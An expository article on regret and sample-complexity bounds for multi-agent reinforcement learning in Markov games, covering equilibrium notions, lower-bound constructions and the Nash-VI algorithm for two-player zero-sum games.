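# Regret bounds for multi-agent reinforcement learning in general-sum episodic games

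## What is a general-sum episodic game, and how is regret in it measured?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers learn by trial and error to act in an environment they all influence. It has played a large part in programs that play Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy at or above human level. Most of its theory uses the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In this model, the players' actions determine both each player's immediate reward and the next situation they all face. A game is general-sum when the players' rewards can be related in any way, so the players may compete, cooperate or do both. A much-studied special case is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

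Players who don't know their environment will play badly at first. Regret measures how far they fall short of a benchmark, added up over the whole of learning, and a regret bound guarantees that this total stays below some formula in the size of the game and the length of play. For a single learner, the benchmark is the best policy for the environment. With several learners no such policy exists, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. Regret is therefore defined using game theory, as how much a player could have gained by deviating.

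### The game and its policies

An episodic Markov game has $m$ players, $S$ states and episodes of $H$ steps, and player $i$ has $A_i$ actions. At step $h$, all players see the current state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ determines a reward $r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ between 0 and 1 for each player $i$, and a probability distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ from which the environment draws the next state. The players play $K$ episodes, each starting from the same initial state $s_1$. The distributions $P_h$ may differ from step to step, and the players do not know them in advance.

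The game is tabular if the states and actions are finite and no assumed structure links them, so a learner must estimate each table entry separately. The game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning, when there is only one player, and to a matrix game when there is only one state and one step.

A Markov policy for player $i$ gives a probability distribution over that player's actions at each step and state, regardless of how the episode reached that state. A joint policy $\pi$ does the same for joint actions. If the players randomise independently, $\pi$ is a product policy. Otherwise it is correlated, which is usually described as a mediator drawing a joint action and telling each player only that player's own part. Correlation is easy to implement in self-play, where one procedure controls all the players and can draw the joint action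 itself.

The value of $\pi$ to player $i$, from state $s$ at step $h$ onward, is the expected sum of its remaining rewards:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_{i,t}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big].$$

Over a whole episode it lies between 0 and $H$.

Now freeze the policies of everyone except player $i$, and write them $\pi_{-i}$. From player $i$'s seat the others have become part of the environment, and what remains is a single-agent problem. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion that solves it, working backward from the last step:

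$$V_{i,h}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s)=\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,V_{i,h+1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s')\Big],$$

with value zero after step $H$. The policy that attains the maximum everywhere is a best response, and $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s_1)$ is the most that player $i$ could earn against these opponents. A best response never needs to randomise, since some single action always attains the maximum.

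### Three equilibria, three kinds of deviation

An equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player gains by deviating. The three standard notions differ in which deviations count and whether players may correlate their actions.

A Nash equilibrium (NE) is a product policy under which every player is playing a best response: $V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)=V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)$ for all $i$. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) satisfies the same equation, but its policy may be correlated. A player who deviates from a CCE must decide to do so before hearing any recommendation from the mediator, and then plays a policy of its own while the others keep following their recommendations.

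A correlated equilibrium (CE) also withstands deviations in which a player sees the recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) formalises such a deviation as a strategy modification $\phi$, a set of functions, one for each state and step, that map the recommended action to the action played. In a CE, no player can increase their value by applying any $\phi$. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also lets $\phi$ depend on the history of the episode, but this gives the player no further advantage when the joint policy is Markov.

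Every NE is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. An NE $\pi$ is a product policy, so the recommendation to player $i$ is independent of the other players' recommendations. Modifying it gives another independent policy for player $i$, which cannot do better than the best response that player $i$ already plays. The second inclusion holds because the modifications allowed in a CE include those that ignore the recommendation and always return the same action at a given state and step. These are exactly the deterministic policies a player could switch to without seeing the recommendations, so if no modification raises the player's value, no such switch does either.

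Small matrix games show that the inclusions are strict. Let two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they earn 1 and ½, if both choose B they earn ½ and 1, and if they differ they earn nothing. A mediator who flips a fair coin and recommends "both A" or "both B" gives each player ¾ on average, and nobody wants to disobey, so this is a CE. It is not an NE, because the players' actions are correlated. (The game's one randomised NE gives each player only ⅓.)

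Adding a third action C for the first player, which pays both players zero whatever the second player does, creates a game with a CCE that is not a CE. The mediator recommends C to the first player and A to the second with probability 0.1, and "both A" and "both B" with probability 0.45 each. The first player earns 0.675 on average by obeying and at most 0.55 by committing to one action in advance, and the second player would not gain by committing in advance either, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because when the first player is told to play C, they know that the opponent is about to play A and would gain by switching to A.

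The distinctions between types of equilibrium mostly disappear in two-player zero-sum games. Liu and colleagues show that if each player independently plays its marginal strategy from a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum matrix game, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

### Which equilibria a computer can find

If the game is known, one can compute an equilibrium by working backward from the last step. At that step, each state is a one-step matrix game whose payoffs are the rewards, and solving it gives each player's value at that state. Adding these values, weighted by the transition probabilities, to the rewards of step $H-1$ gives a new set of one-step games. Repeating this back to the first step means solving $SH$ small games in all.

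For CCE and CE each small game is a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(\mathbf{a})$ of the joint actions. With $Q_i(\mathbf{a})$ for player $i$'s payoff, the CCE condition reads

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}}\pi(\mathbf{a})\,\big[Q_i(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})-Q_i(\mathbf{a})\big]\le 0\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i',$$

which is linear in the unknowns. The CE condition has one such inequality for each pair of a recommended action and a replacement. Two players with five actions each give 25 unknowns, with 10 inequalities for a CCE and 40 for a CE. A solver handles this in time polynomial in the number of joint actions.

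An NE has to satisfy the CCE inequalities with $\pi(\mathbf{a})$ equal to a product of individual probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. Computing an NE of a general-sum matrix game is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Approximation is also hard. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, recall that for two players with $n$ actions each, finding an NE to within $n^{-c}$ is PPAD-hard for any constant $c>0$. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this hardness because of the collapse just described.

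The obstacle to learning an NE is computing time rather than data. Liu and colleagues prove the same bound on the number of episodes their multi-player algorithm needs to learn an NE, a CE or a CCE, but only the NE version must call a subroutine that may run for an impractically long time.

### Equilibrium regret

The equilibrium gap of a joint policy is the most that any player could gain from it by an allowed deviation. Equilibrium regret adds up the gaps of the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ that the players use in successive episodes:

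$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{i}\ \Big(V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}^k}-V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}\Big)(s_1).$$

This is called Nash regret if every $\pi^k$ must be a product policy, and CCE regret if the policies may be correlated. CE regret replaces the best-response value with the value of the best strategy modification, $\max_{\phi}V_{i,1}^{\phi\diamond\pi^k}$, where $\phi\diamond\pi^k$ is $\pi^k$ with $\phi$ applied to player $i$'s actions. For the same sequence of policies, CE regret is at least as large as CCE regret because it allows more deviations. These definitions follow Liu and colleagues, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends them to games in which the players do not see the full state. Papers on two-player zero-sum games often add the two players' gaps instead of taking the larger one, as the formula above does, which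 changes the total by at most a factor of two.

Online learning has an older notion with a confusingly similar formula. The external regret of player $i$ compares what it earned with what the best single policy, fixed for all $K$ episodes, would have earned against the same opponents:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K)=\max_{\pi_i}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_{i,1}^{\pi_i\times\pi_{-i}^k}-V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}\Big)(s_1).$$

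The maximum is now outside the sum, so external regret compares a player's results with those of one policy used in every episode, whereas equilibrium regret allows a new best response in each episode. No player's external regret therefore exceeds the equilibrium regret, but it can be far smaller. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins 1 if the two coins match, the other wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose play cycles through the four combinations of heads and tails. Each player wins half the time and would also have won half the time with any fixed choice, so both external regrets are zero after every full cycle. But in each episode the loser would have gained 1 by turning its coin over, so the equilibrium regret is $K$, the largest possible value.

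If each player's external regret is at most $\varepsilon K$, then drawing one of the $K$ joint policies uniformly at random and playing it gives an ε-approximate CCE, and Foster and colleagues note that the converse also holds. The deviations must include policies that remember the episode so far, since early moves can reveal which of the $K$ policies the opponents are using. Swap regret is related to CE in the same way. *$\widetilde{O}(T^{-1})$ Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) presents it as the more powerful notion because it allows a broader class of deviations. In matrix games, players who each run a standard online-learning rule keep their external regret low without any coordination, but in Markov games, achieving low regret with players who randomise independently is harder than finding an equilibrium.

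### From regret to sample complexity, and why not back

Sample complexity counts the episodes needed before the learner can output a policy whose gap is at most ε. A regret bound gives one almost for free. Suppose the equilibrium regret after $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{CK}$, where $C$ depends on the size of the game. Dividing by $K$, the average gap of the policies played is at most $\sqrt{C/K}$, and this falls to ε once

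$$K\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A policy drawn at random from the $K$ policies has an expected gap of at most ε, so by Markov's inequality its gap exceeds 3ε with probability at most one third. For a single agent, this argument goes back to *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018). *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it for general exponents. If the regret is $f\,K^{1-\alpha}$, then on the order of $(f/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$ episodes are enough to bring the expected gap down to ε. Some algorithms can avoid the random draw. For example, the multi-player method of Liu and colleagues keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each player's value, and outputs the policy from the episode in which the two were closest.

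The conversion requires knowing when to stop. A worst-case bound gives the stopping point in advance, but a bound that adapts to the environment's difficulty does not, because the learner cannot observe that difficulty. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the converted figure may be unattainable for such adaptive bounds.

Going from sample complexity back to regret loses a lot. A sample-complexity guarantee puts no limit on how badly the players do while they are still exploring, and it gives them no reason to improve once they have reached accuracy ε. Imagine an algorithm that explores for $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with a gap of up to $H$ in each, and then plays its ε-approximate equilibrium for ever. Its regret may be as large as

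$$\frac{HC}{\varepsilon^2}+\varepsilon K.$$

With ε fixed, this grows linearly in $K$. Even with the best choice, ε of order $(HC/K)^{1/3}$, it grows as $K^{2/3}$ rather than the original $K^{1/2}$. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proved that this loss can actually occur in single-agent problems. They use a slightly different guarantee, which caps the number of episodes with a gap above ε at order $1/\varepsilon^2$, and they construct an environment where an algorithm meets the cap but still has regret of order $K^{2/3}$. They also propose a guarantee that holds for all values of ε at once, which does convert into $\sqrt{K}$ regret.

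The loss matters in games too. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm that explores with all rewards set to zero, then computes an equilibrium. It needs a reasonable number of episodes, but it has no regret guarantee because nothing steers its exploration toward good play. A regret bound is stronger than a sample-complexity bound, which cannot replace it.

### Episodes, transitions and other units

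The total number of steps is $T=KH$. Many papers state regret in terms of $T$ and sample complexity in terms of episodes, sometimes in the same theorem, and the powers of $H$ then look inconsistent when they are not. The multi-player theorem of Liu and colleagues is a good specimen. Up to constants and logarithms, it bounds the equilibrium regret by

$$\sqrt{H^3S^2\Big(\prod_i A_i\Big)\,T}\;=\;\sqrt{H^4S^2\Big(\prod_i A_i\Big)\,K}.$$

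So $C=H^4S^2\prod_i A_i$, and the conversion gives $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the sample complexity given separately in the theorem. Each episode contains $H$ transitions, so the same result measured in transitions is $H^5S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$.

Papers most often count transitions when the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and joint action the learner chooses. Such a learner never has to play a full episode. Chen and colleagues state their bounds for this setting in transitions, so a factor of $H^4$ in those bounds corresponds to $H^3$ when counting episodes.

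A few other conventions can shift a bound by powers of $H$:

- The letter $T$ itself is unreliable. Dann and colleagues and Foster and colleagues use it for the number of episodes.
- Some papers scale the rewards so that a whole episode pays at most 1, as *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) recommends for comparisons with simpler problems. An error of ε on the scale used here is an error of $\varepsilon/H$ on theirs, so a bound of $C'/\varepsilon^2$ episodes becomes $H^2C'/\varepsilon^2$.
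- Some papers assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The learner then has fewer distributions to estimate. For the single-agent algorithms that Jin and colleagues compare in their Q-learning paper, dropping the assumption multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{H}$.

Unless otherwise noted, all bounds below are in terms of the number of episodes and hold for games with per-step rewards in $[0,1]$ and transitions that may change from step to step.

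### A running example

Formulas with five symbols are hard to compare by eye, so this section uses a small game as a running example. The game has 10 states, 10 steps per episode and 5 actions per player. The first version has 2 players and $5^2=25$ joint actions, and the second has 5 players and $5^5=3{,}125$ joint actions. The target is a gap of at most $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the most a player can earn in an episode. The table applies the bound just converted.

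| | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|
| Joint actions, $\prod_i A_i$ | 25 | 3,125 |
| Individual actions, $\sum_i A_i$ | 10 | 25 |
| Combinations of step, state and joint action | 2,500 | 312,500 |
| $C=H^4S^2\prod_i A_i$ | 25 million | 3.1 billion |
| Episodes for a gap of 1, $C/\varepsilon^2$ | 25 million | 3.1 billion |
| The same in transitions | 250 million | 31 billion |
| Episodes before the regret bound says anything, $C/H^2$ | 250,000 | 31 million |

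No gap can exceed $H$, so regret is never more than $HK$, however the players behave. A bound of $\sqrt{CK}$ is therefore informative only once it falls below $HK$.

These numbers, and all later ones for this game, leave out constants and logarithms. In the two-player version, the missing logarithm alone is about 30 if the guarantee is to hold with 99% probability, and the theorem does not specify its constant. The figures are therefore useful for comparing bounds, but they do not predict how long a program would have to run. Under this bound, adding three players with five actions each multiplies the figure by 125, although the number of individual actions only rises from 10 to 25.

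## How low could the regret of any algorithm be?

A lower bound on regret applies to every algorithm. The usual proof builds a family of games that look almost the same to a learner but have different equilibria, and shows that any algorithm plays badly in at least one of them. Lower bounds describe the worst case, so an algorithm may do far better in an easy game. The bounds below are for self-play in tabular games. Learning against opponents whom the algorithm does not control is harder, and linear models have separate lower bounds.

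### Games in which only one player matters

Adding players who have no influence turns any single-agent problem into a game. We can start with a Markov decision process that is hard to learn and give the learner's role to the player with the most actions. The other players' actions affect neither the rewards nor the transitions, and these players always receive zero reward. They can never gain by deviating, so the equilibrium gap is the active player's shortfall from the best policy, and equilibrium regret is ordinary single-agent regret. This holds for NE, CE and CCE, because recommendations cannot help a player whose best policy doesn't depend on what the others do.

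Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, used this argument for two-player zero-sum games. With $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, they obtained a regret of at least order $\sqrt{H^2S(A+B)T}$, or $\sqrt{H^3S(A+B)K}$ in episodes. The bound already holds for turn-based games, in which only one player acts at each step. With $m$ players the same argument gives

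$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{H^3\,S\,\max_i A_i\,K},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H^3\,S\,\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes}$$

for a gap of at most ε, where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant. The second bound implies the first, through the conversion from regret to sample complexity. Bai and Jin's own sample-complexity bound has only $H^2$. Liu and colleagues give the version with $H^3$ for two players, and credit it to single-agent work by Jin and colleagues (2018) and Domingues and colleagues (2020).

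The two-player bounds contain $A+B$ and the general one contains $\max_i A_i$. For two players these differ only by a constant factor, because the sum is between one and two times the maximum. In the running example, the lower bound on regret is about $224\sqrt K$ with the maximum and $316\sqrt K$ with the sum, a ratio of $\sqrt2$. With many players, the sum can be $m$ times the maximum, so the choice matters. The argument above supports only the bound with the maximum, since it uses one player's actions.

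The table compares these figures with the upper bound of Liu and colleagues, again for a gap of 1.

| Episodes | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, $H^3S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The same with $\sum_i A_i$ (not proved for many players) | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Upper bound, $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 25 million | 3.1 billion |
| Upper bound divided by the proved lower bound | 500 | 62,500 |

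For two players, the factor of 500 is the product of one extra $H$, one extra $S$ and the second player's five actions. For five players, the extra actions alone contribute a factor of 625.

### Where the three powers of H come from

The following single-agent problem produces the full bound. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses a step in the first third of the episode at which to leave. It then walks down a tree, choosing a branch at each step, until it reaches one of roughly $S/2$ leaves. The tree must be shallow enough to cross in $H/3$ steps. At the leaf, the learner takes one of $A$ actions, moves with probability ½ each to a good or a bad state, and stays there. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every step in the last third of the episode, and all other rewards are zero.

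The exception is one secret combination of departure time, leaf and action, which leads to the good state with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. A policy that never uses this combination earns $H/6$ on average, and one that always uses it earns $\delta H/3$ more. For this difference to be about $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ must be of order $\varepsilon/H$.

Each episode tests one combination and returns what amounts to one coin flip. Telling a coin with bias δ from a fair one takes order $1/\delta^2$ flips, which is $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. There are order $HSA$ combinations to test, so the learner needs order

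$$HSA\times\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Two of the powers of $H$ come from the size of the prize: because so much reward depends on one transition, even a tiny bias matters. The third comes from the number of steps at which the exception could occur. It would disappear if the transition probabilities had to be the same at every step.

To get the regret bound, we set δ to order $\sqrt{HSA/K}$, just small enough that $K$ episodes do not suffice to find the secret combination. The learner then loses order $\delta H$ in most episodes, for a total regret of order $K\delta H=\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. This choice of δ requires $K$ to be at least of order $HSA$, or 500 episodes in the running example, since otherwise δ would be too large for a probability.

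### A simulator does not help much

That problem is hard partly because a whole episode yields only one coin flip. A learner with a generative model could flip a leaf's coin directly, using one transition. It would need $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, whereas a learner without a generative model needs that many episodes.

Other games remain hard even with a simulator. In their 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for any number of players $m\ge2$ and any ε up to a constant times $H$. They construct a family of $m$-player zero-sum games in which a learner with fewer than order

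$$\frac{H^4\,S\,\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions fails in at least one game with probability at least ¼. Failing means that the learner's policy has a gap above ε from some starting state. The policy may be correlated, so the bound covers CCE as well as NE. In episodes this is $H^3S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, the same as before.

Spreading the difficulty over all the steps gives a fourth power of $H$. Suppose a learner earns 1 per step until the episode breaks off, which happens with probability about $1/H$ at each step. In every state and at every step, one action lowers this probability by δ. Choosing wrongly once lowers the expected total reward by order $\delta H$, because the learner loses the reward of all the remaining steps if the episode breaks off. Choosing wrongly at most steps lowers it by order $\delta H^2$, so an error of ε corresponds to δ of order $\varepsilon/H^2$.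 Distinguishing two probabilities near $1/H$ that differ by δ takes about $(1/H)/\delta^2=H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Multiplying by the $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action gives $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, and there is decent evidence for this for CCE. With a simulator, an existing algorithm attains the bound with $\sum_i A_i$ in place of $\max_i A_i$. Another algorithm, which learns by playing episodes, attains $\max_i A_i$ but with extra factors of $H$. No known algorithm attains $\max_i A_i$ without those extra factors. If the conjecture is right, the five-player version of the running example needs hardly more data than the two-player version. The best possible regret would still be unknown, because an algorithm with good sample complexity can have high regret while it learns.

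### Nash equilibria with many players

The conjecture cannot hold for Nash equilibria of general-sum games with many players, because the amount of data needed to find one must grow exponentially with the number of players. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) point out in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* that this happens even with one state, one step, two actions per player and no randomness in the rewards. They rely on a result about payoff queries, in which an algorithm names a joint action and learns exactly what each player would earn from it. A query is the same as an episode in a one-step game without noise.

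With two actions each, $m$ players have $2^m$ joint actions, so an algorithm can learn the whole game in $2^m$ queries. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes at least $2^{cm}$ queries for some constant $c>0$, even when the required accuracy stays fixed as $m$ grows. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved an exponential bound for a strict kind of approximate equilibrium in which players may use only nearly optimal actions. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, showed that an ordinary approximate equilibrium, in which players may occasionally use bad actions, still takes $2^{\Omega(m/\log m)}$ queries, where Ω means "at least order". Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, removed the logarithm and proved the bound even if a small fraction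 of the players may play badly.

Rubinstein's argument starts from a path through a network with exponentially many nodes. The algorithm knows where the path begins, can ask for the neighbours of any node along it, and must find another end. In the worst case it can do little better than follow the path one node at a time.

The next step is to draw the path inside a high-dimensional cube and define a continuous function $f$ from the cube to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a function has a fixed point, where $f(x)=x$. Rubinstein designs $f$ to move every point a noticeable distance except near the ends of the path, so finding even an approximate fixed point locates an end. Far from the path, $f$ moves points in a way that does not depend on where the path runs, so evaluating it there does not help an algorithm find an end. An error-correcting code keeps successive nodes of the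 path far apart in the cube. This makes the movement large in many coordinates at once, which is why the result holds even when some players play badly.

Finally, $f$ is turned into a game between two groups of players. The first group's randomised choices encode a point $x$, and the second group's encode a point $y$. The first group wants $x$ to be close to $y$, and the second wants $y$ to be close to $f(x)$. Both are satisfied only when $x=y=f(x)$, so finding an approximate NE also gives an end of the path.

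The lower bound also rules out Nash regret of at most $\sqrt K$ times a polynomial in $m$. By the same conversion from regret to sample complexity, an algorithm with such regret would give an approximate NE after polynomially many episodes, with probability of at least, say, two thirds. One could check each candidate with few samples of the other players' actions and start again if it failed, which would contradict the lower bound. In the worst game, the average Nash gap therefore stays above a constant for exponentially many episodes, whatever the algorithm.

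The result gives no figure for the five-player version of the running example, because nobody has given a useful value for $c$. It also doesn't prove that the full product $\prod_i A_i$ is necessary, since $2^{m/100}$ would be exponential too.

### Why correlated equilibria escape

The proof works only if the players randomise independently, because their strategies then determine a single point in the cube, and the equilibrium conditions force that point to be close to a fixed point. A correlated policy can mix joint actions that correspond to many different points, none of them near a fixed point.

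There is also a fast algorithm for correlated equilibria, which Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, describe. Every player repeatedly plays the game using a rule that keeps its regret low. With $A$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, they play $16\ln(2mA)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Picking one of the joint actions played so far, uniformly at random, is then an ε-approximate CE with probability at least ½. If it isn't, the players start again. Each player needs at most $A$ queries per round, so the expected total is at most

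$$\frac{32\,mA\ln(2mA)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For fifty players with two actions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 1.7 million queries, while the game has about $10^{15}$ joint actions. Every CE is a CCE, so the algorithm also finds a CCE.

An algorithm can find a CE efficiently only if it is randomized and its answer is approximate. Hart and Nisan prove that a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries even to find a CE with a gap of ½. They also show that the complexity of finding an exact CE is exponential when both the queries and the length of the answer are counted. They leave open why the problem becomes easy only when both relaxations are allowed. Regret bounds allow both, so neither result rules out low CE or CCE regret. Song and colleagues show that approximate CE and CCE of Markov games can also be learned without an exponential number of episodes.

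With only two players, exponential growth in $m$ is not a concern, but the number of joint actions can still matter if the required accuracy is very high. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) shows that in two-player constant-sum games (equivalent to zero-sum games) with $A$ actions per player, even a randomised algorithm needs order $A^2$ queries to find an NE with a gap of $1/(6A)$. This does not improve on the single-agent bound when rewards are noisy, because $A/\varepsilon^2$ is already $36A^3$ at that accuracy.

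### Exploring before seeing the rewards

In reward-free learning, the number of episodes needed also grows with the number of joint actions, even in a two-player zero-sum game. The learner first collects data without seeing any rewards, then receives the rewards for the actions it tried. Liu and colleagues prove that this takes at least order $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $AB$ is the number of joint actions.

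Their proof uses matrix games like the following one, in which the first player picks a row and wants a high payoff, and the second picks a column and wants a low one. A plus stands for an average payoff of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and a minus for $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+&+&-&+&+\\+&+&+&+&+\\+&+&-&+&+\\+&+&-&+&+\end{pmatrix}$$

The first player should pick the second row, the only one without a minus. A learner that sees rewards can find this row with order $(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithms. It tries a few rows in each column until it finds the bad column, then searches that column for the one good entry. A learner that doesn't see rewards can't tell which column is bad, so it has to sample all $AB$ entries about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times each.

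To extend this to Markov games, Liu and colleagues put a separate matrix game at each state and step, with $\varepsilon/H$ in place of $\varepsilon$, and make the transitions uniformly random whatever the players do. Each of the $SH$ matrix games needs about $H^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Every episode provides $H$ samples, so learning all the games takes about $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The bound for the tree problem has an extra factor of $H$ because each episode there provided only one useful observation.

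For two-player zero-sum games, the reward-free algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs order $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when ε is small, so the reward-free lower bound is tight except for a factor of $H^2$. In the two-player running example, this lower bound is 25,000 episodes, which is less than the single-agent bound of 50,000. The reward-free bound becomes the larger of the two when both players have more than $H$ actions. With 100 actions each, it is 10 million episodes and the single-agent bound is 1 million. For the number of episodes to scale only with individual actions, an algorithm must therefore use the rewards it has already seen to decide where to explore next.

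## How is the near-optimal bound for two-player zero-sum games obtained?

The best equilibrium-regret bound so far for two-player zero-sum Markov games grows as $\sqrt{H^3SABK}$, where the players have $A$ and $B$ actions. It matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors, a term that matters early in learning, and a factor of $AB$ where the lower bound has $A+B$. Liu and colleagues proved this upper bound for the algorithm Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Nash-VI).

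Nash-VI builds on VI-ULCB (Value Iteration with Upper/Lower Confidence Bound), which Bai and Jin published in 2020. VI-ULCB was the first self-play algorithm to achieve $\sqrt K$ regret in these games without a simulator or an assumption that the players can easily reach every state. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2ABT}$, or $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$ in terms of the number of episodes. Nash-VI makes three changes to VI-ULCB, of which one removes a factor of $\sqrt S$ from the regret, another removes a factor of $\sqrt H$, and the third makes the computation tractable.

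A zero-sum game needs only one reward, $r_h(s,a,b)$, which the maximiser, with policy $\mu$, tries to increase and the minimiser, with policy $\nu$, tries to decrease. $V$ is the maximiser's value and, as before, a dagger marks a best response. The regret is the sum over episodes $k$ of $V_1^{\dagger,\nu^k}(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}(s_1)$, the two players' combined gain from deviating in episode $k$.

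### Optimism with an opponent

A single agent can explore efficiently by being optimistic. It estimates the transition probabilities from its data, computes values backward from the last step with a bonus for every rarely tried action, and plays the policy that looks best. Either the policy is as good as it looks, or the agent collects data on an action it had overrated, which shrinks that action's bonus.

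Two players with opposite goals need two estimates, an upper one for the maximiser and a lower one for the minimiser. Bai and Jin point out that this creates a circularity, because the maximiser can't choose the best action under the upper estimate without knowing what the minimiser will do, and the minimiser has the same problem. They solve this by treating each state as a one-step game, in which the maximiser's payoffs come from the upper estimate and the minimiser's losses come from the lower one, and having the players use an equilibrium of that game.

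The two payoff matrices differ, so this one-step game is general-sum even though the underlying game is zero-sum. VI-ULCB computes a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game, a PPAD-hard problem. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds one quickly in practice. They also give a polynomial-time alternative that explores first and then plays one fixed pair of policies, but its regret grows as $K^{2/3}$.

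Regret compares each policy with a best response to it, so the upper estimate must exceed what a best-responding maximiser would earn against the minimiser's current policy. Estimates that only bound the equilibrium value from above and below are not enough, because the minimiser's policy may be easy to exploit even when the learner knows that value almost exactly.

### One episode of Nash-VI

Let $N$ be the number of times the players have chosen the joint action $(a,b)$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The estimate $\widehat P_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ is the observed frequency of each next state. For any function $V$ of the next state, $P_hV(s,a,b)$ is its average under the true probabilities and $\widehat P_hV(s,a,b)$ its average under the estimated ones. Before each episode, Nash-VI works backward from the last step, starting from values of zero after step $H$:

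1. For every joint action the players have tried, it computes an upper and a lower value,
$$\overline Q_h=\min\big\{r_h+\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\gamma+\beta,\ H\big\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\big\{r_h+\widehat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\gamma-\beta,\ 0\big\}.$$
Untried joint actions keep the values $H$ and $0$. Here $\beta$ is an ordinary bonus that shrinks as $N$ grows, and $\gamma$ is the auxiliary bonus,
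$$\gamma=\frac{c}{H}\,\widehat P_h\big(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\big),$$
where $c$ is a constant.
2. At every state, it finds a joint distribution $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$ that is a CCE of the two matrices:
$$\mathbb E_\pi\overline Q_h\ \ge\ \max_{a'}\mathbb E_\pi\overline Q_h(s,a',b),\qquad \mathbb E_\pi\underline Q_h\ \le\ \min_{b'}\mathbb E_\pi\underline Q_h(s,a,b').$$
3. It sets $\overline V_h(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\overline Q_h$ and $\underline V_h(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\underline Q_h$, and moves on to step $h-1$.

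The players then draw each joint action in the episode from $\pi$, and the algorithm updates its counts. The two-player running example requires solving 100 linear programs, each with 25 unknowns, before every episode.

A one-step example shows where this procedure sends the players. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player has two actions, and they have tried every joint action except one. Ignoring the bonuses on the other three, the matrices might be

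$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

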